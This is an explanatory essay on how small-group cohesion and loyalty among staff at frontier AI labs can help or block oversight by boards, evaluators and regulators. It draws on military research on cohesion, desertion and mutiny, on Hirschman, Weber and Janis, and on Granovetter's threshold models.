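# Small-group loyalty and institutional oversight in organizations building advanced AI

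## What cohesion, loyalty and oversight mean in an AI lab

Frontier labs are companies that develop the most capable AI models, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Each answers to a board of directors, and outside evaluators and government agencies examine parts of its work. These overseers do not train the models, and they run few of the tests. Directors therefore depend on the people who built a model to tell them whether it is dangerous, and to stop work on it if the board decides to hold it back. Those people have often worked together for years in a small team, and some of them joined because of the team's leader.

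Institutional oversight is the formal power of a board, committee, auditor, evaluator or regulator to learn what an organization does and to stop or change it. In practice, that power depends on staff who have ties to one another and to a leader. These ties can help, since people admit mistakes to colleagues they trust and will carry out an unwelcome decision when a leader they respect asks them to. But they can also lead a team to keep a bad test result to itself, or lead staff to treat a board's decision as a matter of choosing sides. Armies have faced this problem for far longer than AI companies, and most of the terms for it come from military research.

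### Three directions of cohesion

Cohesion is the strength of the bonds that keep a group's members committed to one another and to their task. Military writers care most about whether those bonds hold under pressure. Edward Meyer, the US Army's chief of staff in the early 1980s, defined unit cohesion as bonding that sustains soldiers' commitment to each other, the unit and the mission "despite combat or mission stress". Frederick Manning, a retired Army colonel, quotes this definition in *Morale and Cohesion in Military Psychiatry* and notes that it leaves out whether the soldiers are satisfied or comfortable.

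In 2007, Guy Siebold, who studied cohesion for the US Army, described what he called the standard model, which sorts bonds by whom they connect.

- **Peer cohesion**, also called horizontal cohesion, joins members of the same primary group, a small group whose members deal with one another daily and face to face. Four engineers who have shared night duty on a long training run, and who fix each other's errors without being asked, have it.
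- **Leader cohesion**, or vertical cohesion, joins members to their immediate leader. A safety researcher shows it when she takes a half-formed worry to her team lead because he has shielded her from blame before.
- **Organizational cohesion**, or secondary cohesion, joins members to the larger institution. An engineer who has passed through three teams, feels nothing much for his current manager and still turns down a rival's better offer has this kind.

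A person can have a great deal of one and little of the others, but they also interact. In Manning's account, soldiers come to accept the aims of the leaders they see every day. Those leaders belong to higher groups of their own, so "in theory" they pass the aims of high command down to the ranks. But a leader who disagrees with headquarters can pass that disagreement down just as well. Manning treats the regiment as part of the answer, because it is small enough for a soldier to identify with and large enough to survive one faint-hearted leader.

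Military research on these bonds has mostly measured ties among peers rather than ties to leaders. *Longitudinal studies on cohesion in a military context* (Fors Brandebo, Börjesson and Hilmarsson, 2022) reviewed 35 studies that followed military personnel over time. Of the 15 that looked for causes of cohesion, 13 measured peer cohesion and two examined leader cohesion as a separate bond. All 18 that looked for effects measured peer cohesion, and three of those reported separate results for leader cohesion. So when a military study finds that "cohesion" benefited soldiers, it usually means ties among peers, or several kinds of ties combined in one score. Researchers know much less about the bond to a leader, which matters most when a board wants to overrule or replace that leader.

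### Friendship and the shared task

Cohesion in each of the three directions can be social or task-based. Social cohesion consists of friendship, liking and closeness. Robert MacCoun's 1993 definition, reproduced on UC San Diego's *social cohesion* page, adds a general preference for spending time together. Task cohesion is a shared commitment to a goal that the group can reach only by working together. Two researchers who avoid each other at lunch may still have strong task cohesion. Fors Brandebo and colleagues found 18 studies of cohesion's effects, only one of which measured and analysed the two kinds separately.

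The British sociologist Anthony King (2006) argued in *The word of command* that military sociologists had paid too much attention to comradeship and too little to training in explaining what holds a unit together under fire. He watched young Royal Marines officers on their course between December 2003 and May 2004, and concluded that units hold together mainly through drilled communication.

In one of his examples, a commander explains the plan before an attack over a model of the ground built from earth, sticks and stones, so that all thirty soldiers share the same picture. The commander then questions his subordinates, who repeat the plan aloud in their answers, and each soldier learns that all the others have understood it too. On the march, thirty men strung out over 200 yards pass back a hand signal that marks a rendezvous, and each must point to the same spot. If each man pointed to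 where he was standing, the first and last might have meeting points 200 yards apart. Under fire, a section commander can say "final position" and the supporting team knows from practice where to stay, what to shoot at and when to stop.

King's best case is a Royal Marines group whose machine-gun and anti-tank sections had a large brawl aboard HMS Ocean shortly before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. When the enemy ambushed the group near Basra on 30 March, the anti-tank men carried ammunition to the machine guns and the machine-gunners fired the anti-tank missiles. In *The Word of Command*, King argues that friendship mostly follows from competence. He cites a paratrooper in the Falklands whose friendship with a private cooled after the private stood up during a battle to put on waterproof trousers.

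The brawl is good evidence that men can fight well beside people they dislike, but weaker evidence that friendship does not matter. The two sections fought each other, so soldiers within each section may still have been close friends. King's account also draws on an interview he held with the group a year after the ambush, and he accepts that units cohere only when their soldiers know each other personally.

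Siebold answered King in 2007 and King replied, but the exchange settled little, partly because they used "cohesion" to mean different things. Käihkö and Haldén (2020), in *Full-Spectrum Social Science for a Broader View on Cohesion*, called it "a classroom example of how scholars ignore each other's comments". King (2021), in *Broadening the Perspective on Military Cohesion*, explained that in his later book on infantry combat the word meant combat performance itself, while the bonds between soldiers were crucial to their motivation. Siebold's model concerns the bonds. In King's usage, cohesion cannot cause good performance because it is good performance. Siebold's usage leaves open whether bonds produce performance, and is more useful for asking how bonds affect oversight.

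King's observation about training still applies to a lab. A team that has rehearsed how to halt a training run, with fixed words and known roles, might well halt it on a board's order even if many of its members did not get along. A team that has rehearsed only launches will be good at launching, but not necessarily at halting. King also records how British forces handle disagreement while a commander is giving orders. Questions are welcome, but if a debate breaks out, the commander pauses and someone takes the objector aside to hear the objection. This keeps the group united and gives the objector a hearing, but very few people know there was an objection, and an overseer would have to learn of it from one of them.

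### Loyalty to colleagues, a leader, an institution and a mission

Unlike cohesion, which describes a group, loyalty belongs to a person. The philosopher John Kleinig, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Loyalty* entry, defines it as a practical disposition to persist in an attachment that one values for its own sake, where persisting may involve sacrifice. A loyal person protects the other party's interests, or at least does not endanger them. Kleinig judges loyalty more by whether someone stays when staying requires sacrifice than by how warmly they feel. The definition doesn't require the attachment to be good, so it also covers loyalty to gangs and crime families.

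People in a lab can be loyal to particular colleagues, to a leader or to the institution, among other things. Loyalty to a leader is personal if it would survive the leader's loss of office. Loyalty to the institution is attachment to the company and its rules, whoever is in charge. Kleinig traces the separation of ruler and office to the decline of feudal monarchy, when subjects who despaired of a corrupt king insisted that they were still loyal to the institution of kingship, partly to avoid a charge of treason. Similarly, when a chief executive leaves for a competitor, an employee with personal loyalty follows, while one who is loyal to the company stays and works for the successor.

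The fourth object is a mission, such as developing AI safely, though philosophers disagree about whether one can be loyal to a mission. Josiah Royce, who built an ethical theory around loyalty in 1908, defined it as devotion to a cause. Others hold that one can be loyal only to people and groups of people, and that "commitment" or "integrity" are better words for sticking to a principle. Kleinig leans towards this narrower view. For oversight, the choice of word matters less than who interprets the mission. A leader can say what she wants and a company can write rules, but nobody officially speaks for a mission. Employees have to interpret it, and many will adopt the leader's interpretation. They and others can then mistake their loyalty to the leader for loyalty to the mission.

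An invented case shows how the four can conflict. A team of six is testing a new model a week before launch. In three of forty runs, the model gives usable help with making a biological weapon. An earlier round of tests had found nothing, but it turns out that one team member had used a weaker method than the plan required. The head of research hired all six, and they admire her. She has promised customers the launch date and has asked the team to bring any problem to her first. Company rules require the team to report a result like this to the safety committee within a day.

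Someone thinking mainly of the colleague would repeat the tests quietly, so that the colleague can correct her own record before anybody asks who missed the problem. That takes two days, by which time the team has broken the rule. Someone thinking of the head of research would take the result to her and let her decide who else hears of it. Loyalty to the company means filing the report that afternoon, including a description of the faulty first round, whether or not the head of research approves. Loyalty to the mission probably requires the same report. If the committee lets the launch go ahead, it may also require refusing to work on the launch, or whistleblowing, which means reporting the danger to someone inside or outside the company who has the power to act.

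Loyalty to the mission can also favor launching on time. A tester who believes that a less careful competitor will release a similar model next month may sincerely conclude that keeping to the schedule is safer. Loyalty to the company is ambiguous too. According to a review of Kleinig's *On Loyalty and Loyalties* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he treats improving a troubled organization from within, instead of leaving it, as a model case of loyalty. By that standard, an employee who files an embarrassing report is more loyal to the company than one who protects its launch date.

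Small changes to the details of the case would remove most of the conflict. Suppose the head of research forwards every bad result to the committee the same day and thanks whoever found it. Loyalty to her and loyalty to the company then require the same act. Suppose also that the team has a group norm, an expectation that members enforce on one another, that hiding an error is far more shameful than making one. The colleague would then want her mistake in the report, and her friends would expect her to put it there.

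### Who oversees a lab and what they need from staff

The board of directors is at the top. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the only body that oversees senior management's decisions. Some companies add a separate governing body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is part of a share structure that divides control among several parties. Below the board, a committee of senior managers typically decides whether a model is safe enough to train further or release. Campos and colleagues propose a chief risk officer who challenges those managers but doesn't make the risk decisions, and internal auditors who report to the board rather than to the executives they examine. Outside evaluators test models and review the company's safety arguments. Regulators are furthest from the work and rely heavily on what the company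 discloses.

All of them need information and compliance from staff. Information means true and timely accounts of what the models do and what the company has done. Compliance means carrying out decisions that staff may dislike.

| Overseer | Information it needs | Compliance it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Board or trust | An account of the risks that managers have not softened | Staff carry out a delay, or work under a new chief executive |
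| Internal safety committee | Test results before launch, including embarrassing ones | Teams hold a launch until the committee clears it |
| Outside evaluator | Access to models and documents, and straight answers | Staff keep to the agreed test conditions and fix what the evaluator finds |
| Regulator | Incident reports that match the company's own records | The company changes or withdraws a model when ordered to |

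Campos and colleagues observe that the people who create and notice risks often work several levels below senior management, and that managers at each level have reasons to pass good news upward and hold bad news back. If each of four levels passed on half the bad news it received, about 6 percent would reach the top, even if no one lied. Independent auditors and evaluators can bypass those levels. Campos and colleagues value them because they are not subject to the peer pressure within teams, though the staff they question still are.

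Outside evaluators have to ask AI companies for much of their evidence, as the work of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, shows. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave the evaluators access to their most capable internal models. METR also reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of AI systems automating research, drawing on five passages missing from the public text, a draft of an internal review, and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR lists these materials in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* and tries to mark where nonpublic evidence shaped its conclusions. An evaluator can check some answers against documents and the model itself, but it has to trust the people answering for the rest and cannot ask about a problem that nobody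 has mentioned.

Any one team member who knows a secret can reveal it, but refusing to carry out a board's decision is more effective when many people do it together. A board can replace one engineer who refuses, but it can hardly replace most of the company at once. OpenAI's directors faced this problem in November 2023, when most of the staff threatened to follow the chief executive whom the directors had just dismissed.

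## Theories of how loyalty strengthens or blocks authority

A close-knit staff can carry out a board's decision unusually well, or unite against it. The American sociologist Morris Janowitz, who had studied the German army's cohesion in the Second World War with Edward Shils, thought the outcome depended on what a group expects of its members. In *Sociology and the Military Establishment*, Janowitz (1959) warned that studying only what makes small units close is misleading, because a very close unit can still impede the army's goals. Cohesive groups help an organization when the standards they enforce are "articulated with", or connected to, "the requirements of formal authority".

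### Janowitz's condition

Janowitz compared two cases of segregation in the US military. In separate Black units, he wrote, group norms led the men to feel that military authority was belittling their dignity. Japanese Americans also served in segregated battalions, but they set out to demonstrate their loyalty and worked well with the chain of command. The comparison is weak evidence because Janowitz did not measure how close-knit either set of units was and explained both outcomes after the fact. Still, it suggests that an institution can itself cause a group to disconnect from it, since the army's own policy had given Black soldiers good reason to distrust the army.

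Janowitz thought that small groups usually take their norms from the larger organization and from civilian society, then enforce them. A board that finds a norm of silence in a research team should therefore look at whom the company promotes and how its executives respond to bad news.

The immediate leader does much of the work of connecting a team to the larger institution. Soldiers expect their commander to defend them against arbitrary interference from above, but he is also the last link in the chain of command. If he identifies too closely with his men, he weakens that chain, and if he keeps his distance, morale becomes mechanical. Janowitz found that in American forces the senior sergeant usually faced this conflict. He cites a study of Air Force first sergeants in which squadron officers tended to want the sergeants to have less authority, while the sergeants and their subordinates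 wanted them to have more. The head of a research team has much the same job. She protects her engineers from executives' whims, but she also has to send the executives test results that will embarrass those engineers.

An organization can also deal with cliques by breaking groups up. The US Army moved soldiers individually, and Janowitz remarked that it was as if a democracy believed destroying units with traditions would guarantee civilian supremacy. But a sociologist who served in 1954 and 1955 saw draftees hold back from every group they joined because they expected to be transferred. A lab that moved its engineers every few months would have fewer cliques, but its staff would also be less likely to trust each other enough to admit a mistake.

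Janowitz's condition implies more generally that cohesion should push people harder towards the group's norm, whatever it is, because approval and exclusion matter more to members of a cohesive group than to near-strangers. Suppose that loose teams report half of all faults, close teams with a norm of openness report 80 percent, and close teams with a norm of silence report 20 percent. A researcher who pooled equal numbers of the two kinds of close team would get an average of 50 percent and wrongly conclude that cohesion makes no difference.

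The prediction would lose support if cohesion moved reporting in the same direction under both norms, for instance if close teams hid more faults even where members had said privately beforehand that hiding faults was shameful. It would also lose support if members of close teams broke their group's norm as often as members of loose teams. For either test, researchers need to measure the norm before they observe the behavior, because inferring a norm of silence from a team's silence makes the prediction impossible to refute.

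*Organizational Weapons* attributes military cohesion to soldiers' identification with the armed organization, and finds theoretical and empirical inconsistencies in explanations based on small-group solidarity. If this is right, a lab should put more effort into building attachment to the company than into the culture of each team. But the paper equates cohesion with cooperative effort towards the organization's goals. This definition has much the same drawback as King's, because six friends who jointly hide a bad result from the safety committee would not count as cohesive.

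### Leaving or speaking up

In a 1970 book, the economist Albert Hirschman considered people who, unlike Janowitz's soldiers, can resign when they disagree with their superiors. When an organization gets worse, its members or customers can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them slower to leave and gives them a reason to try voice first. A complaint also carries more weight if the person making it could credibly leave.

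Hirschman's best-known example was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad even though shippers could send their goods by truck. The customers who minded most had already switched, so the railway lost the people who would have complained loudest. This implies that easy exit can also leave a lab with fewer objectors. A team of twenty might include four people who would oppose a risky launch. If rivals hire all four within a year and the company replaces them with people who are less worried, the next launch could be just as risky without anyone objecting. A board that judged safety by the number of complaints would then think that safety had improved.

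Hirschman had in mind loyalty to an organization. If staff are loyal to a leader instead, they may put up with a decline in the company's safety practices and still threaten to leave when the board dismisses that leader. Staff who make this threat are using exit as a form of voice, and a credible outside offer strengthens the threat.

Hirschman later thought he had underrated voice. In an essay with the same title as his book, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, he recalled having treated exit as generally free except where loyalty was present, and voice as requiring time, effort and sometimes money. He now described situations in which using voice becomes a benefit in itself, as when people value taking part. This probably favors some kinds of voice over others, since signing a letter with admired colleagues can be a pleasure, but writing alone to a safety committee about a colleague's faulty test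 rarely is.

### Obedience to a person

In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922), the German sociologist Max Weber divided authority into three types according to why people accept it. Under legal authority, people obey rules, and they obey an official only within the powers of the office. Traditional authority rests on custom, and charismatic authority rests on devotion to one person whom followers regard as exceptional.

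Weber expected real cases to mix legal, traditional and charismatic authority. A lab's chief executive may hold legal authority from the board and also have the devotion of staff who believe that nobody else could build advanced AI safely. As long as the executive and the board agree, an observer cannot tell which kind of authority the staff are obeying. If the board dismisses the executive, it removes only the legal authority, and the staff may remain devoted.

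Weber considered followers' recognition decisive for charismatic authority, and *Charisma disenchanted* (2013) argues from a close reading of his work that such authority comes more from this recognition than from a leader's magnetism. Even a shy researcher could have it if her colleagues credited her with unique judgment. A board assessing her charismatic authority would therefore learn more from her staff than from her.

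Weber's charismatic leader calls followers to a mission and can override the rules. The followers have no careers or fixed duties. Weber summed up the attitude with a biblical formula, "It is written . . . but I say unto you". Legal authority, as he describes it in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, instead has offices with defined powers, supervision from above and a right to take grievances upward. The American sociologist Talcott Parsons wrote in his introduction to the book's English edition that a charismatic claim conflicts by definition with the legitimacy of an established order. At a lab, the conflict would appear if staff skipped a safety committee's procedure because their leader had told them that the mission could not wait.

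Charismatic authority also depends on success. Weber thought it would probably disappear if a leader failed for long, especially if followers stopped benefiting. A run of disappointing models might therefore weaken a lab leader's authority over staff more than proof that he had misled the directors would. The board would meet the most resistance if it dismissed him while the company was doing well.

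Succession is difficult because charismatic authority depends on the relationship between a leader and his followers. According to the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's *Routinization* entry, this authority cannot directly survive the loss of the leader, so followers must turn it into something more stable. LibreTexts' *Charismatic Authority* lists six ways to choose a successor: a search, a revelation, a choice by the original leader, a choice by qualified staff, inheritance, and the transfer of charisma to an office. If a lab's founder or his inner circle picks the successor, the board may have little say. A successor whom the board picks alone may start with only legal authority.

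Transferring devotion to the office would suit a board best, but it is hard to arrange. According to the commentary on Weber that Heller reproduces in *Depersonalized Charisma in Institutional History*, officeholders can exercise this kind of authority only because people believe the institution itself has extraordinary powers, and few engineers are likely to believe this of an audit committee.

Janowitz describes a study of about 70 tactical episodes from the airborne landings in Normandy, which offers some evidence on how well a new leader can command by rank alone. When the drop had broken up the original unit, few of the episodes succeeded, and officers or sergeants who gathered men they had never commanded almost always did badly. Those men had also landed in confusion, often without their equipment, so an unfamiliar leader was only one of their problems.

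### Groupthink

Groups can also fail because their members sincerely agree. In the early 1970s the psychologist Irving Janis proposed the idea of groupthink to explain disasters such as the American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. He argued that members of a highly cohesive group, especially one cut off from outside advice, may start to seek agreement and stop testing their plan against the evidence. The eight symptoms he listed include a feeling of invulnerability, an unquestioned belief in the group's morality, pressure on dissenters, and members who act as "mindguards" by keeping unwelcome information from the rest.

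In a cover-up, team members know they are hiding something to protect a colleague, and one might eventually confess. But if groupthink has led a lab team to believe a model is safe, its members could have an excellent whistleblowing channel and never use it, because they see nothing to report. An overseer would need someone outside the team to repeat the tests.

The evidence partly supports Janis at best. James Esser's *Alive and Well after 25 Years* reviews case studies, including one of price-fixing in the electrical industry that found cohesion, insulation and three of Janis's symptoms of groupthink. It also covers a 1979 study in which Philip Tetlock compared leaders' public statements in supposed groupthink cases, such as the Bay of Pigs, with statements about successes, such as the Marshall Plan. In the groupthink cases, leaders spoke more simplistically about policy and more favorably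 about their own side but were no more hostile towards their opponents, so two of Tetlock's three hypotheses held. Public speeches are only indirect evidence of private deliberation, because a leader can simplify a subtle argument for an audience.

Janis set a stricter test in 1989, which an article in The Psychologist quotes. He required that practically all the symptoms appear, along with the conditions that should cause them and the bad decision-making that should follow. The price-fixing case fails this test because it had only three of the eight symptoms. The article finds no empirical support for the claim that high cohesion produces the whole set of defects. Case studies are also weaker when researchers start from a known disaster, because they may then read ordinary agreement as a symptom. Janis's list is still useful as a set of warning signs, but a board has no good reason to infer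 poor judgment from a team's closeness alone.

### Ten people who know about a danger

When people decide separately whether to report a danger, a report can be likely even if each person will probably stay silent. If ten people know about a danger and each has an independent 20 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that all ten stay silent is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. The chance that at least one reports it is therefore about 89 percent.

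Suppose instead that all ten follow the team lead, who reacts in favor of reporting one time in five. Either everyone reports or nobody does, and the chance of a report falls from 89 percent to 20 percent. If they follow her half the time and decide independently the other half, the chance is 0.5 × 89 + 0.5 × 20, or about 55 percent.

| How the ten decide | Chance that at least one reports | Average number of reports |
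|---|---|---|
| Independently | 89% | 2 |
| By one shared cue half the time | 55% | 2 |
| Always by one shared cue | 20% | 2 |

Each person has a 20 percent chance of reporting in all three rows. An accurate survey of individual willingness to report would therefore give the same result for all three teams, even though an overseer would be far more likely to hear from the independent team.

Adding people to the team does not make a report more likely if they all follow the same cue. If each person has a 20 percent chance of reporting, twenty people acting independently would produce at least one report almost 99 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent if they all follow one cue. Adding one outsider who ignores the cue and has the same chance of reporting would raise that 20 percent to 36 percent. This supports including an evaluator whose friends and career are outside the team.

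A shared cue can also help the overseer. If the team lead has made it clear that she wants every danger reported, so that her reaction favors reporting 95 times in 100, the united team is more likely to report a danger than ten people deciding independently. When the united team reports, all ten members do so. The independent team produces exactly one report about 27 percent of the time, and a manager can more easily dismiss a lone complaint. These results are consistent with Janowitz's view that unity helps or harms depending on the norm.

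### Thresholds and a public count

A refusal to work under a new chief executive takes many people, whereas one person can report a danger alone. Each person deciding whether to join the refusal will want to know how many others have. Granovetter (1978) modeled such decisions in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will, which is the point where the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks. Granovetter mostly illustrated the model with riots, but he also applied it to strikes, where a worker has a lot to lose by being one of only a few strikers.

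In Granovetter's main example, 100 people stand in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of rioters they need to see before they join. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. Granovetter then replaces the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2. The instigator still breaks the window, but everybody else needs to see at least two rioters, so the riot ends with one person, even though the average threshold is almost identical in the two crowds.

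The general rule is r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the share of people who have joined by time t and F[r(t)] is the share whose thresholds are at or below r(t). The process stops when the two shares are equal. Such jumps can occur even without an artificially even spread of thresholds. Granovetter found that when thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six as the standard deviation increases to about 12.2, then jumps to nearly 100.

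The 100 people could be a lab's employees deciding whether to sign a letter threatening to resign unless the board reinstates a dismissed leader. In the basic model, everyone responds to what everyone else has done. In a real company, people mostly see what their own team does, so an employee who would sign once 60 others had might never learn that they had. A public count lets her see how many have signed, which brings the company closer to the model and allows people with high thresholds to act within hours.

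People are influenced by who has joined an action as well as by how many. In Granovetter's example, someone has a threshold of 50 percent, meaning she will join once half the crowd has. So far 48 people have joined and 52 have not. She knows 20 of them, of whom 15 have joined, and she gives each friend the weight of two strangers. By her count, 63 out of 120 have joined, or 52.5 percent, so she joins too. But friendship does not always help an action spread. When Granovetter's team simulated friendship networks in a crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, the most common result for most of the settings they tried was a single rioter.

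An organizer can use the signature count to get past the point where signing stalls. In the crowd that stopped at one signature, a single extra one, given as a favor to a friend, brings the count to two, and everyone else then follows. A board could stop a letter with as little effort by persuading one early signer to wait for an explanation, but it would have to reach the right person in time and would rarely know who that was.

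Full participation is also weak evidence of how strongly people feel. Of the 100 who join in Granovetter's example, only one would have acted alone. He warned that "it is hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes", which applies to the 2023 staff letter at OpenAI as much as to a riot. It also applies to failed protests, since a letter with one signature may come from a company where almost everyone would have signed once two others had.

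### How far armies resemble labs

Much of the evidence on loyalty comes from armies, so its relevance to AI labs depends on how alike the two are. Members of both depend on one another, keep secrets from outsiders, spend long hours together and believe that the stakes are high. Janowitz linked several of these conditions to cohesion. He thought that weapons contribute most to cohesion when they keep a crew close together and talking, and that a prestigious weapon adds to a crew's solidarity. The team training a lab's most important model also works closely together on something prestigious, and secrecy leaves its members few other people to discuss the work with.

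The comparison between soldiers and AI researchers is weaker when it comes to danger. Janowitz wrote that cohesion rises, up to a point, as a threat comes closer and a mission's importance becomes clear. A soldier's own life is at risk, while AI researchers may think their work could kill a great many people but are seldom in immediate danger from it. They may also disagree about whether the threat is their own model or a competitor's. A sense of mission can still unite them, and in some ways a lab may be more intense than a peacetime army. Janowitz noted that in the 1950s, peacetime service was a job from 8 to 4:30 for most members of the army.

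The largest difference between soldiers and AI researchers is the freedom to leave. Weber observed that soldiers and factory workers are both under authority, but that military discipline is formally involuntary while the worker submits by contract. Janowitz quotes a conclusion from *The American Soldier*, a large wartime study, that the best single predictor of combat behavior was knowing that a man was a soldier. The role put him where he had to fight or take the official consequences. AI researchers can resign, even as a group, without the court-martial that soldiers risk by refusing together. If a rival wants their skills, they may have new jobs within days or receive a joint offer. Military cases will therefore tend to overstate how well an AI organization can keep people who disagree with it.

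Equity has no close military equivalent either. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military Mission* treats differences in goals as a basis for understanding how military and other bureaucracies behave. A lab that sells its models has a commercial goal, and its staff often have a financial stake in meeting it. An employee who would forfeit shares by leaving may stay through a dispute, and may be less willing to report something that would lower their price. If the board removes a leader whom investors trust, she has a financial reason to want him back even if she does not like him, which an observer could easily mistake for personal loyalty.

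Military evidence is therefore a better guide to what happens inside a team, where people protect one another and enforce norms, than to a confrontation between staff and a board. Even inside a team, an engineer is freer than a soldier to report a danger, because she can work somewhere else if her colleagues shun her, while a soldier usually has to go on living with his unit.

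## Military records of cohesion, desertion and mutiny

Armies and navies record desertions and mutinies. Historians and sociologists have used these records, along with interviews and letters, to study whether close ties keep people obedient. The best-known study, of German prisoners of war, found that they do. Later work has complicated that finding, partly by looking at soldiers who had stopped believing in their war.

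### Why German soldiers fought on

The German army kept fighting in 1944 and 1945 long after it had any realistic hope of winning. *Cohesion and Disintegration in the Wehrmacht in World War II* (Shils and Janowitz, 1948) tries to explain why. Both men had worked in Allied psychological warfare, and much of their evidence came from prisoners. Interrogators questioned some near the front, interviewed others at length in rear areas, and polled large samples every month. The Allies wanted to know which appeals might persuade German infantrymen to surrender.

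Shils and Janowitz concluded that a German soldier's relationships within his company explained much of why he fought and why he surrendered. He kept fighting as long as the men around him gave him comradeship, esteem and a sense of power. They thought Nazi convictions sustained the army's unity "only to a very slight extent". Sergeants and junior officers contributed much to that unity, since prisoners mostly described them as brave, competent and considerate, and a squad held out longer under leaders its members could identify with. The study is therefore evidence about soldiers' bonds with their leaders as well as with their comrades, though people usually cite it for the latter.

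Prisoners are an awkward sample for this question because they had good reason to play down their Nazism to their captors, and soldiers who fought to the death were never interrogated. Shils and Janowitz did acknowledge that there was a hard core of committed Nazis, and that most ordinary soldiers believed in Hitler's good intentions until late in the war.

The historian Omer Bartov objected that the fighting in the east had quickly left many soldiers with no such group to be loyal to. *We are Trying... to Change the Face of the World* (Fritz, 1996) quotes a corporal in the 98th Infantry Division who reported 75 percent casualties in his company in the autumn of 1941 and counted 20 men left on 26 October. A soldier in another division wrote that 80 percent of the officers had fallen within weeks of the invasion. Bartov concluded that Nazi ideology, absorbed at school, in the Hitler Youth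 and in the army, held these men together after their friends had died.

Fritz read soldiers' letters and diaries and agreed with Bartov that ideology mattered, but he thought Bartov had considered only its hatreds. Many soldiers also believed that Nazism had redeemed the defeat of 1918 and built a national community that crossed class lines. The letters are biased, since criticizing the government could bring a death sentence. Fritz replied that nobody forced soldiers to praise the regime, and that censors never opened many of the letters.

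One reply to Bartov is that the groups recovered. According to an account of the 253rd Infantry Division on the military history site Weapons and Warfare, the losses of late 1941 and early 1942 damaged the cohesion of its companies but did not destroy it, and the companies soon regained cohesion as convalescents returned and recruits arrived. This is only one division, and the historian Robert Rush found that small-group bonds were very weak by the second half of 1944. Rush credits terror with holding the army together. *Organizational Weapons* cites estimates that the German army executed between 13,000 and 30,000 of its soldiers for desertion or dishonorable behavior, but it questions whether fear is a sufficient explanation, because the opposing British army held together with much milder discipline.

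Comradeship, belief and fear probably all contributed, though nobody can now measure how much each did. According to the same account, the lasting bond between brutalized veterans and younger, more thoroughly indoctrinated recruits formed the basis of the 253rd Division's barbarous conduct in the east. Janowitz held that cohesion helps an organization when the group's norms fit its formal authority. The division largely met that condition, and its cohesion led to atrocities. A lab team whose norms fully match the company's wishes could likewise help a company that wants to mislead a regulator.

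### Neighbors who stayed and neighbors who left

The American Civil War offers a better test of peer ties, because soldiers on both sides often enlisted with their neighbors and could desert with little fear of execution. *Frontline Leadership* (Ferrara, Dippel and Heblich, 2025) reports that about 220,000 Union soldiers deserted and the army executed 147 of them, roughly one in 1,500. If most men stayed, something other than punishment kept them there.

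In *Cowards and Heroes*, Costa and Kahn (2001) studied 303 Union companies of roughly 100 men each. They had no direct measure of friendship, so they measured how alike the men were in birthplace, occupation and age. For birthplace and occupation they used a fragmentation index, which usually gives the chance that two people picked at random belong to different categories. If pᵢ is the share of the company in category i, the index is 1 − Σpᵢ². A company with 90 farmers and 10 clerks scores 1 − (0.81 + 0.01), or 0.18, while one split evenly between farmers and clerks scores 0.5.

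They then counted the days until each soldier deserted, went absent without leave, was arrested or rose from private to officer. Soldiers were less likely to shirk when the men in their company were more alike in ethnicity, occupation and age. Company make-up mattered more than measures of ideology, such as the local vote for Lincoln, or of morale, such as the share of recent Union victories.

The Los Angeles Times' *UCLA researchers study social forces shaping human behavior during war* describes two companies from this research. Company D of the 36th Regiment, full of neighbors and relatives from Worcester County, Massachusetts, saw heavy action and had no desertions. Company B of New York's 47th, which mixed city men with farmers, lost 16 percent to desertion. The comparison probably overstates the effect of close ties, because the New York company also included laborers paid to serve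 in place of conscripts, who may have cared less about the war to begin with.

Some of the pressure on these men came from home. Costa and Kahn point out that because nobody censored the men's letters, a soldier's neighbors could report his cowardice to the whole town. The social penalty could last well after the war. *Shame and Ostracism* finds that men who deserted for good were more likely to move to another state than men who never deserted or who deserted but came back to fight, even though deserters no longer faced any legal punishment. The effect was stronger among deserters from communities that had supported the war.

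In a 1991 article on North Carolina's Confederate soldiers, the sociologist Peter Bearman found that companies of men from one locality deserted less than mixed companies early in the war but more by the end. McLauchlin (2015), a scholar of desertion in the Spanish Civil War, summarizes the change by saying that groups of hometown friends who fought together in 1861 were often deserting together by 1865.

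When a company left Lenoir, North Carolina, at the start of the Civil War, "nearly every man, woman, and child" turned out to see it off, a soldier later recalled (quoted in Browning, 2019, *In Search of All That Was Near and Dear to Me*). NCpedia's *Civil War Desertion* describes how wives across the state later wrote to their husbands in increasing numbers, urging them to desert because their families were hungry or in danger. In August 1863, a South Carolina officer wrote that it was "no longer a reproach to be known as a deserter" (quoted in McLauchlin).

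The same ties can press a soldier to stay or to desert, depending on how his comrades view desertion. Let s be how much he cares about their opinion, and d the share of them who would think less of him if he deserted. If all the others would approve, the net pressure on him to stay is s(2d − 1). The table gives invented values for a loose company, where s is 1, and a close one, where s is 3. Positive values mean pressure to stay, and negative values mean pressure to leave.

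| Comrades who would think less of a deserter | Loose company | Close company |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.8 | +2.4 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | −0.4 | −1.2 |

A close company can go from the most reliable to the least reliable without any change in the men's friendships. Costa and Kahn studied soldiers on the winning side, and their main result averages over the whole war, so it would mostly reflect the top row. Bearman compared the beginning of the war with the end, and the soldiers he studied moved from the top row to the bottom row.

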